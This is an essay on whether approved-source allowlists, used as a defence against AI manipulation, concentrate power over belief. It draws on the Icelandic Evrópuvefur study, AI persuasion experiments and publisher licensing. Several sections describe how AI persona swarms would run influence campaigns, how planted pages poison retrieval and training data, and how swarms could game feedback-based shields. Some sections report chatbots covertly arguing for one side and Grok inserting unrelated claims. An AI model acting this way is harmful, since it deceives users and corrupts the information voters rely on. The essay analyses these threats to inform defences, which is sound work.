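# Would allowlists of information sources, adopted against AI manipulation, concentrate power over belief?

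## What an allowlist of sources is, and the argument that it is dangerous

An allowlist of information sources is a list of approved sources. A person or program that follows one accepts information from those sources and excludes everything else by default. Allowlists are one possible defence against AI-scale manipulation, meaning deceptive or covert attempts to change beliefs, which AI makes cheap, personalised and numerous. A political objection to them is that whoever decides what goes on the list gains a good deal of power over what people believe if enough of them rely on it.

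An example of an allowlist comes from Iceland, which voted on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Voters rejected the idea by 52.8% to 47.2% (Associated Press, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations to join the European Union*, 2026). In the months before the vote, a team at the University of Iceland was preparing Evrópuvefur, an AI service that answers citizens' questions about the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of the service that searched the open web with one that could draw only on the service's own archive, about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013.

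A voter might ask the archive-only version what EU membership would mean for Iceland's fishing quotas. If the archive covers the question, the voter gets an answer based on vetted material. Otherwise, the voter will usually get a notice that the material is missing, even if many good pages on quotas exist elsewhere. An assistant that may consult only approved websites works the same way on a larger scale.

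### What happens to a source nobody has heard of

Suppose that two websites that no one has rated appear in the same week, a month before the vote. A retired fisheries economist runs the first, which gives a careful estimate of the quotas. Someone with a stake in the result runs the second, a lookalike full of figures that an AI invented overnight.

An assistant that works from an allowlist fetches neither page. This stops the fraud, but it also excludes the economist until the list-keeper (the person, body or system that decides which sources are on the list) adds the economist's site. A blocklist excludes only the sources on it, so both sites would reach the voter. The blocklist can't stop the fraud until someone spots it, and the fraudster can move to a new address the next day.

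Ranking puts sources in an order of preference without barring any. The economist's page can still surface, but an assistant uses a limited number of pages (the Icelandic service's web answers cited about six sources each), so a low enough rank has nearly the same effect as a ban. Labelling attaches a mark to each page, such as "unrated" or "state-owned", for the reader to weigh, and doesn't change which pages the assistant uses. Both new sites would carry the same "unrated" mark, and the voter would have to work out which one to believe.

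Real products do not always separate these devices clearly. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user of ChatGPT's research feature can enter a set of websites and confine the search to them. A switch on the same screen turns that allowlist into a ranking, which gives the listed sites more weight but still searches the rest of the web. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* describes a misleadingly named "preferred domains" setting that restricts results to the domains entered, up to 20 of them; the matching blocklist holds up to 2,000. Conversely, the open-web version of Evrópuvefur had a list of trusted domains in its instructions, but nothing enforced the list, so it was only a ranking preference.

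### Who keeps the list, and whom it binds

Two allowlists with identical contents can confer very different amounts of power, depending on who wrote them and who has to follow them.

| Kind of allowlist | List-keeper | Whom it binds | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the user | The user, or whoever wrote the list the user copied | That user | Edit the list |
| Set by a company as a default | The firm or institution that runs the service | Everyone who uses the service | Change the setting, if there is one, or use another service |
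| Required of companies by law | A regulator, or a rater that the law recognises | Companies, and through them their users | Find a service outside the law's reach |
| Enforced on the network by a state | The state | Everyone on the network | Technical evasion |

Users can make their own allowlist by choosing sites in ChatGPT's site picker and switching off full-web search. Most company defaults are set by developers who build products on top of an AI model. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, these developers can name up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Its sample code limits a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide to five medical and public-health sites. People who use the finished product may not know that such a list exists. The Evrópuvefur archive also counts as a company default here, although a university keeps it.

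The closest familiar equivalent to a legally required allowlist is the broadcasting licence, where a regulator decides which stations may go on air. A network allowlist goes further, because the state has network operators carry approved sites and block the rest, without needing the cooperation of any website or app. But Keith Raymond Harris, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, points out in *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that people often evade state control of online content with virtual private networks, which route traffic around the controls. Some governments therefore settle for making unwelcome material inconvenient to reach.

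Several allowlists can also apply at once. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an organisation can set a domain list for all its requests to the model, and a single request can narrow that list but cannot widen it. If a user has a personal list, the service has a default list and the country has a legal list, the user can reach only the sources that appear on all three. Each added list may remove sources but never adds any. A reader who is free to move between rival assistants, however, can reach any source that appears on at least one of their lists. A world full of allowlists could therefore be quite open or quite closed, depending on whether readers can choose between lists or are bound by all of them at once.

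### The argument in five premises

Einarsson and colleagues write that restricting a public service to approved sources makes it more reliable but also "concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list". That concentration of power is the core of the worry about allowlists, but the full argument requires three more terms.

A chokepoint is a single point through which most information must pass, so whoever controls it controls the flow. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses the word for the power of some states to cut adversaries off from international networks.

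Epistemic power is the ability to shape what other people believe by controlling the information or the trust signals they receive. *Charismatic machines* (Barisione, 2026), a sociological account of generative AI, emphasizes trust signals, defining epistemic power as the capacity to shape shared perceptions of credibility and to confer legitimacy. Whoever keeps an allowlist controls both information and trust signals, because listing a source puts it in front of readers and marks it as trustworthy.

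Capture is control of an outlet or a list-keeper, by pressure, payment, ownership or technical compromise, for ends its users would reject. Dragomir (2026) explains in *The Architecture of Media Capture* that the term comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes agencies that come to serve the industries they are supposed to regulate. Dragomir's definition of media capture is narrower than the one here and covers only a cartel of government and business that controls most or all of a country's news media.

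The argument then runs as follows.

1. AI makes material from unknown sources too risky, or too costly to check.
2. People, companies and states will respond by approving sources.
3. The keeping of lists will gather in few hands and give those hands power over belief.
4. Someone will capture or abuse that position.
5. No less concentrated defence does the job.

If all five premises hold, societies that try to protect themselves from AI-scale manipulation will end up with a chokepoint over belief that is in bad hands, and with no better option. The conclusion needs every premise, so a reader who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). If only the last premise fails, the other four are still a warning, but there is a remedy, which is to build the other defence.

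**AI makes unknown sources too risky or too difficult to check.** Judging an unfamiliar website took effort long before AI, but AI is supposed to increase the number of such sites and the skill behind them. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who planted a made-up claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. The premise is false if checking gets easier as fast as faking does, for instance because AI screeners recognise manipulative messages about as well as attackers' AI writes them. All four kinds of list depend on the premise, but to different degrees. A cautious user needs only a suspicion about one subject to justify a personal list. If a state closes its network to unlisted sites, the premise must hold for nearly everybody on nearly every subject, or the closure does more harm than good.

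**People, companies and states will approve sources.** This prediction would be false if most of them settled for ranking or labelling sources, or did little. Firms that sell search to AI developers currently give opposite advice. Parallel's *Source policy* warns that lists of domains can significantly reduce the quality of results, and tells customers to use them only when absolutely necessary, for example to comply with rules about permitted material. Yandex Cloud's *WebSearch* documentation recommends the narrowest possible set of sites, but for speed, not to prevent manipulation. Lists adopted for convenience would still give whoever chooses the sources the same control as lists adopted out of fear.

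The prediction could also be right about some actors and wrong about others. A user has to take the trouble to write or copy a list, a single company has to decide to make one its default, and a government has to be willing to impose one by law or at the network level. Companies might adopt lists widely even if legislatures never do.

**A few groups will control the lists most people use, and this will give them power over belief.** This premise combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own. Farrell and Newman draw on research relevant to the first, which finds that large, complex networks tend to produce a few hubs with far more connections than everything else. Lists might well follow this pattern, since copying a respected list is much easier than vetting thousands of sites. But Farrell and Newman are arguing against a view they attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye,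 that networks can have several hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to diminish over time. If that view fits lists better, with many in use and people able to switch easily between them, the premise is false.

How much power an allowlist gives its keeper over belief depends on how else people learn things. Harris uses the term "epistemic domination" for a relation in which one party can control the evidence available to another, but not the reverse. It comes in degrees, and it exists even if the stronger party never uses that control. Prominent media figures have some of this power over their audiences, but Harris writes on the Blog of the APA that the wide choice of media greatly weakens it. A list-keeper's power is similarly limited when readers also watch television and talk to their neighbours.

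A central place in a network may not be enough to shut others out, either, if the law doesn't give the power to do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could cut other states out of international financial messaging, but that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to demand the same on the internet.

Legal and network lists concentrate control over sources as soon as they are adopted, unless the law recognises several competing raters. How much company defaults concentrate control depends on how few companies most people use. Lists that users choose themselves concentrate control only if the users all copy them from the same few places.

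**Someone will capture or abuse the position.** Power over evidence can be harmless or even beneficial. Harris gives the examples of parents and teachers, who steer children towards good information. So a list-keeper could hold the power described in the previous premise and still do no wrong. Those who expect capture or abuse appeal mostly to history. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the observation that control of information has played a significant role in coups and in the erosion of democracies. Dragomir describes how governing parties capture media regulators by changing appointments, mandates or budgets until licences and frequencies go to friendly outlets. A 2025 survey of eight EU countries, which Dragomir co-wrote, found effectively independent regulators only in Finland.

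The premise that someone will capture the list-keeper's position would be false if list-keepers mostly stayed honest for long periods, whether because of legal safeguards or because their users would otherwise leave. Dragomir accepts that the same regulatory instrument may lead to capture in one country and meet successful resistance in another. If someone merely could capture the position, the argument supports safeguards for lists but not rejecting lists altogether.

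Who might capture an allowlist depends on the kind of list. A company's list is open to pressure from the company's owners, its advertisers or a government, and a legally required list is open to pressure from whoever appoints the regulator. The state already controls a network list, so the only question is whether it will abuse that control. A personal list is a poor target unless an attacker can corrupt the software or a ready-made list that thousands of users have copied. The premise also leaves out honest mistakes by a list-keeper, which reach everyone who relies on the list. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a paper in the philosophy of science, warns that a centralised approach built on technology and law risks leaving confidence in AI's competence without enough challenge.

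**No less concentrated defence works.** A single working alternative would make this claim false, and Einarsson and colleagues name several candidates. Provenance standards attach a record of where content came from and how someone altered it. Experts independent of the answering service could label sources without being able to veto them. Readers could also choose, before asking a question, which sites the answer may draw on. Einarsson and colleagues say that few mainstream systems offer this last control, although ChatGPT's research feature now does. They have not tested any of these remedies on users. The alternative has to work for ordinary people with little time, not just for the careful minority who would have checked anyway.

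The premise that less concentrated defences don't protect people well enough applies to company defaults, legal requirements and network lists. It cannot apply in the same way to user-chosen lists, because a list that each reader keeps is itself one of the less concentrated defences. If user-chosen lists protect people well enough, the premise is false, and the argument becomes a case for them over the other three kinds of allowlist.

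## How much manipulation AI adds, and how much of it an allowlist would stop

The first premise is that AI makes material from unknown sources too risky, or too much work to check. The risk depends on how many people AI manipulation reaches and how much it can sway them. Since 2025, researchers have measured persuasion in detail, mostly in conversations with chatbots. They know less about how many people it reaches, and most of the disagreement over AI disinformation is about that number.

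### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported on 76,977 UK adults who each talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation took nine minutes. On average, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation. The team followed up on one model, GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month.

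Information persuaded people more than rhetorical technique did. Models prompted to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving a model details about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but inexpensive tuning could make up for size. The team trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade from a dozen drafts. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it where no AI company can monitor it.

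The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making many claims. A manipulator could probably get much of the same effect with true but one-sided material, which a list-keeper who checks sources only for accuracy would have no reason to exclude.

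Opinions about famous politicians seem harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, Science in Poland reported. The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and got shifts of about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political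 advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Newer models have beaten skilled people at the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems did 4.6 points better. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not help the debaters much. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers forced it to write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

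That result supports the part of the premise about checking. Nobody can look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and participants were bad at guessing which ones were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied. But most of the persuasion wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

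*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK experiments also found no clear advantage for tailoring, but in them a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The UK experiments deserve more weight on the effect of conversation because they had nearly 77,000 participants.

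### How a swarm of AI personas would work

The chatbots in these experiments had a captive audience, but someone who wants to influence an election has to find an audience and usually can't say what the conversation is for. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of AI agents might get around these problems with little human supervision, by keeping lasting identities, pursuing a common goal across several platforms and adapting to the responses they get.

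Suppose an operator wanted Icelanders to believe that EU membership would end their fishing industry. The operator would give the system that goal and a few thousand personas, each with a name, a face, a job and a memory of its past posts. The agents would first map the online groups where Icelanders talk, then join the ones most open to the message. Some would spend weeks discussing football or the weather. Then a retired skipper in one group and a young mother in another would raise the same worry about quotas, in different words and on different days, and other personas would like the posts and add their own stories. The system would compare the reactions, drop the versions that got little response and spread the successful ones across the network.

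A reader who sees the claim in five places is likely to treat them as five independent sources. Agreement among sources is good evidence only if their errors don't share a cause, and here all five have the same author. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions on what their peers seem to think more than on evidence, so the apparent consensus may persuade more than any of the arguments. The variety in wording and timing also defeats older detection software, which looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting such operations, cites a test in which detectors trained on traditional bots lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models.

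Much of this is already feasible on cheap equipment. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) ran four small models on consumer hardware and had them play eight political characters in 180 debates taken from Reddit. The models stayed in character and became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and notes that such consistent characters may be easier to detect.

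The best evidence that AI is being used for manipulation comes from a New York Times report, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). It reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts about politics, with minimal human involvement. The reporters cited US officials and security researchers, and described the campaigns as crude.

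Schroeder and colleagues have in mind more than opening accounts and posting automatically. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information networks, uses "swarm" only for systems that largely run themselves, not for people who use AI to manage many accounts. It concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. So it is reasonable to prepare for swarms, but nobody has yet measured their effect on public opinion.

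### Material planted for AI systems to find

A manipulator can also write for the machines that people consult rather than for people directly. There are two ways to do this, and an allowlist affects them differently.

One way to manipulate an AI system's answers is to target retrieval, the step in which the system fetches documents before writing an answer from them. The manipulator publishes a page on a question that few other pages address, copies it to many sites so that a search is likely to find it, and waits for someone to ask. The assistant then repeats the claim in a neutral tone, as happened with the journalist's made-up claim that Einarsson and colleagues mention. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, observes that the model need not malfunction. It can summarise its sources faithfully and still mislead if someone has contaminated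 them.

The other way is to target training data. If enough copies of a claim are online when a company collects text for its next model, the model may learn the claim and repeat it without fetching anything. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda is already trying this. It duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and get few visitors, which suggests that the sites are meant for the software that gathers text for AI.

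The network's success is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited it in 2025. Alyukov and colleagues replied that AI systems cite the network's sites mostly on topics with little reliable coverage. If they are right, planted pages are a danger mainly on those topics. A few bad pages have a lot of competition on a question that hundreds of good pages answer, but they may have none on a rumour about a single harbour town.

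An allowlist would keep the planted page out of the answer about the harbour. It would have nothing to put in the page's place, but a gap is better than a falsehood. Honest reporting on the harbour would also fix the problem, without excluding anyone, if the assistant could find it. A list that controls what the assistant retrieves doesn't affect claims the model has already learned in training.

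### Why the effect outside experiments may be small

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people who choose to hear its arguments, but they doubt that many people will. The best test so far took place shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only in passing, when the conversation gave it a natural opening.

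Eight weeks of the covert method moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Another group had a single open conversation about basic income at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 percentage point for the covert method, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation.

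One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. That isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among participants who did get the message because of the experiment. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. Some participants also noticed the persuasion. As a group, those who had the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

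Users brought up the midterms themselves in only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The people who do ask tend to be the most politically engaged, and they are usually the hardest to persuade. Sceptics make this point about demand when they argue that political material mostly reaches people who look for it, and that these people tend to have made up their minds.

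Some of the other evidence for the sceptical view is old. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large operation on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Humans wrote that material and most of the advertising behind the estimate of less than one point. These results show how hard it is to get the attention of people who aren't interested, but we can learn little from them about a system that can hold a separate conversation with each person.

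The finding about exposure does not have this weakness. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate test both models shifted people's views strongly when they argued openly. The experiment does not show how much a less restrained operator could do. The researchers told the chatbot to be subtle, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. They think an AI system that drew on biased sources might have had a larger effect, and they cite a July 2026 New York Times article about politicians trying to change what chatbots say about them.

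In a smaller experiment, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give some of them a favourable picture and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the main result, and a good part of that shift remained three weeks later. A slant seems to shift opinion much more when the user has come to talk about the subject, as people do when they look something up with an AI assistant.

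In the Icelandic referendum, the losing side was 5.6 points behind, so a tie would have required 2.8% of voters to switch sides. If an open conversation wins over 21 people in every 100, a campaign would have had to hold one with about 13% of all voters, all of them on the winning side, and close enough to the vote for the effect to last until then. At the covert rate of 1 in 100, even reaching everyone on the winning side would have changed only about half a percent of the votes, which might decide a very close election but would have been too few to change this result.

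The first premise is therefore true in some cases but doubtful in general. Users have good reason to be careful about what an assistant fetches on a thinly covered topic, especially if the answer may affect how someone votes. That could justify a personal allowlist, or a default one in a service such as Evrópuvefur. The evidence falls far short of justifying a list that a state enforces on its whole network. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

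### What an allowlist stops, misses and makes worse

None of these experiments restricted people to an allowlist, so its effect on manipulation has to be inferred. The inference is easiest for sources that depend on being unknown. A strict list would block lookalike websites, the hundreds of copied Pravda domains and nonexistent research institutes. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT and ran such an institute. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark, after one of its fake identities.

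Sock puppets, accounts whose owners pretend to be someone else, are harder to stop. A list that approves individual authors excludes them. But most lists that AI developers can set today approve whole domains, so listing a social network or forum lets in every account on it. A swarm could also comment on articles on any listed news site that allows it.

An allowlist doesn't help when someone deceives an approved source. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how the people behind the Russian operation Dark Clark planted fabricated stories in legitimate Latin American media outlets. They also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Because the events really took place, an approved newspaper could have spread the propaganda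 by reporting on them accurately. The second operation in OpenAI's report, from Iran, also placed articles under the names of invented journalists.

A list of sources also doesn't control the AI system that reads them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, but an assistant that fetched only approved pages and consistently chose the passages that favoured one side would be much harder to catch. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. An allowlist wouldn't detect such changes, and it has no effect on persuasion that arrives by private message or through a friend who has already been persuaded.

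In some cases the list would do harm. Once a false story is in an approved outlet, the list lends it credibility and removes some of the sources that might have contradicted it. Lautman's account of Dark Clark appeared in a personal newsletter, which a strict list could easily leave out, although OpenAI had published the findings first, so a reader might have found them anyway. Users who can see only approved pages also have fewer chances to discover what a slanted assistant left out. Manipulators would adapt too. If unknown sites no longer reached anyone, they would have more reason to spend months building up a fake journalist who can get published in a known one.

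Swarms may also target the list itself. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm and would learn from users' feedback. They warn that swarms could submit feedback themselves to "whitelist their own propaganda and blacklist legitimate opponents". Any allowlist that takes nominations or complaints from the public has the same weakness, and attackers gain more by exploiting it as more people rely on the list.

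## How AI systems choose the sources they rely on

The second premise is that people, companies and states will respond to AI manipulation by approving sources. AI companies already choose sources whenever their assistants look something up, so their products offer an early test of this premise. Few of these choices rely on a list, and search engines and publishers make some of them.

### From a web page to an answer

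In the Icelandic referendum example, a retired economist published a careful estimate of fishing quotas on a new website. Seven decisions affect whether an AI assistant would pass that estimate on to a voter.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the training data | The AI company, within limits that websites set | Almost nothing |
| Which pages are in the search index | The search engine behind the assistant | Sometimes the engine's name |
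| Which pages rank highest for a question | The search engine, then the model | The pages cited, but not the ones passed over |
| Which sources the model's instructions favour | The AI company, or the developer who built the product | Usually nothing |
| Which domains the assistant may fetch | The developer, or the user if there is a setting | The user's own settings, but rarely the developer's |
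| Which publishers have a licensing deal | The AI company and the publisher | Announcements, but seldom the terms |
| Which crawlers a website turns away | The website's owner | A public file on the site, which few readers know about |

Training data is the hardest of these for a user to inspect. For *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen tested four leading models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. All four gave a lot of accurate information about Canadian current events. This information must have come from their training data, and a user usually can't trace such information back to a newspaper.

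The amount of text a source contributes matters at this stage. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that one open training dataset held over 40 times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its press can apparently shape what a model learns even if no AI company has approved its outlets as sources.

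An assistant that searches the web can find only what its search engine has indexed. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, says that Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's. OpenAI has used both Bing and Google but has been less open about it. News Corp and a group of newspapers that includes The New York Times have both sued Brave, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). News Corp accuses Brave of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. A ruling against Brave could therefore change what Claude can find.

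The search engine then ranks the pages, and the model selects which to use. Citations give the user an imperfect idea of which pages it used. NPR mentions research that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results.

Companies sometimes approve a source outright. Before the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic arranged for Claude to use voting information from one provider, Democracy Works (Newsradio 95 WXTK, *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms*, 2026). Voting rules suit this approach because questions about them have right answers and few people dispute who knows the answers.

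Other election questions are harder. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. These contests tend to get little press coverage, so the assistant has few sources to choose from and each one has more influence on its answer.

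### What the Icelandic study found

The best direct comparison between approved sources and the open web comes from Evrópuvefur, the Icelandic service that answers questions about the EU. Einarsson and colleagues had an AI write 287 questions based on the referendum debate. Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once from the service's archive and once from the open web. Five social science students who knew about EU affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each on seven criteria, such as factual accuracy, and flagged any source they considered unfit.

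The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read (65 of 187) and in 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). But they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and an archive article only as out of date, so they had no way to flag a biased archive article. Most of the web flags (87 of 110) were for untrustworthiness, and the reviewers complained mainly about partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of documents the model could have cited directly. They flagged about one in ten of the sources cited, so a typical flagged answer also had several acceptable sources.

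The web version addressed the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the archive version. When the archive version didn't address the question, its response was nearly always that it lacked the material.

When Einarsson and colleagues counted only the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of the archive answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. The archive's sources were also more often relevant (78% against 65%), while accuracy was about the same. Across all responses, the web answers were publishable more often (67% against 52%), but that count included notices of "not enough information", which fail several criteria at once because nobody would publish them as answers.

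The archive version answered only questions that experts had written about by 2013. Those may have been easier, which could partly explain this reversal. Still, the result suggests that restricting an assistant to vetted sources reduces the number of questions it can answer more than it reduces the quality of its answers. How many it can answer depends on how well the list is maintained. Nobody had updated this archive for 13 years, so it had nothing on the 2026 debate, and a well-maintained one would surely have answered more than half the questions.

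Web answers with a flagged source did not score significantly worse for readability, or for addressing the question, than those without one, so a voter could not have told from the writing which were which.

The study also tested whether telling a model which sources to prefer is enough to make it use them. The web version's instructions included a list of trusted domains, and the researchers ran the 287 questions with and without the list. Including it raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%. Most citations still went elsewhere, so a company that wants a model to cite only listed domains has to enforce the list in software.

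The service launched with a list of trusted domains copied from a fact-checking site about the referendum, which a doctoral student had built with the help of AI. Einarsson and colleagues chose the site because it was open and documented and had already sorted its sources by reliability. They accept that their "trusted" label may reflect the site's judgments.

In 287 answers, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the test of the trusted-domain list, the same model with nearly the same instructions cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The researchers know of only two differences between the original runs and the test: the test made the model return its citations in a fixed format, and the two took place a few days apart. The original answers also favoured outlets with right-leaning audiences, while the test answers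 did not, and apparently nobody chose either pattern.

Einarsson and colleagues still do not recommend an approved list. They think such editorial power is a poor fit for a public body and for open access to information, and would prefer that services measure and disclose how trustworthy their sources are.

The study is small, and its figures are rough. The reviewers could see which version had produced an answer, and only 18% of the answers had more than one reviewer, so each objection counted in the 35% usually came from a single student. Einarsson and colleagues concede that people who study the EU may have leanings. The findings about RÚV and the trusted domains don't have this problem, because they only required counting citations.

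### What publishers withhold and what they sell

A website can use a public file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers (the programs that fetch pages for search engines and AI companies) to stay away. AI companies often have one crawler for training data and another for answering questions, so a site can block one and allow the other. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only about 6% of websites blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. But 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages, according to a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream that FDD cites.

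Publishers of falsehoods have less reason to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites were much more likely to restrict AI crawlers than misinformation sites were. Of 13 very popular misinformation sites that had a robots.txt file, nine did not fully block any AI crawler. As good outlets withhold more of their work, the average quality of the pages an assistant can fetch falls.

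Many publishers block crawlers because they want payment. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, had logged 99 by September 2026, and training was becoming a less important part of them. Tobitt reports that Meta's deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year and that OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India could be worth about $5 million. Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed its first paid news deal, with the Associated Press, in November.

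The effects on readers can be large. In late 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. ChatGPT never used the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, which has tried to block AI companies. According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI replied that it respects the choice of publishers who don't want ChatGPT to use their content. The BBC was also missing from Gemini's answers, but Google's AI Overviews used it for about half the questions. Gemini used the Guardian in 53% of its answers, so the deal with OpenAI can't be the only reason for the Guardian's prominence.

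A source missing from an AI system's answers can return through a deal with the company that runs the system. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced partnerships that will feed news into answers from Siri, its voice assistant. The partners include the BBC, CNN, the Associated Press and the Washington Post, according to Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026). The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple will pay publishers out of a pool based on how much it uses their work. A publisher's income from the deal therefore depends on how often Apple's system picks its work, which would give Apple some leverage over publishers if the sums became important to them.

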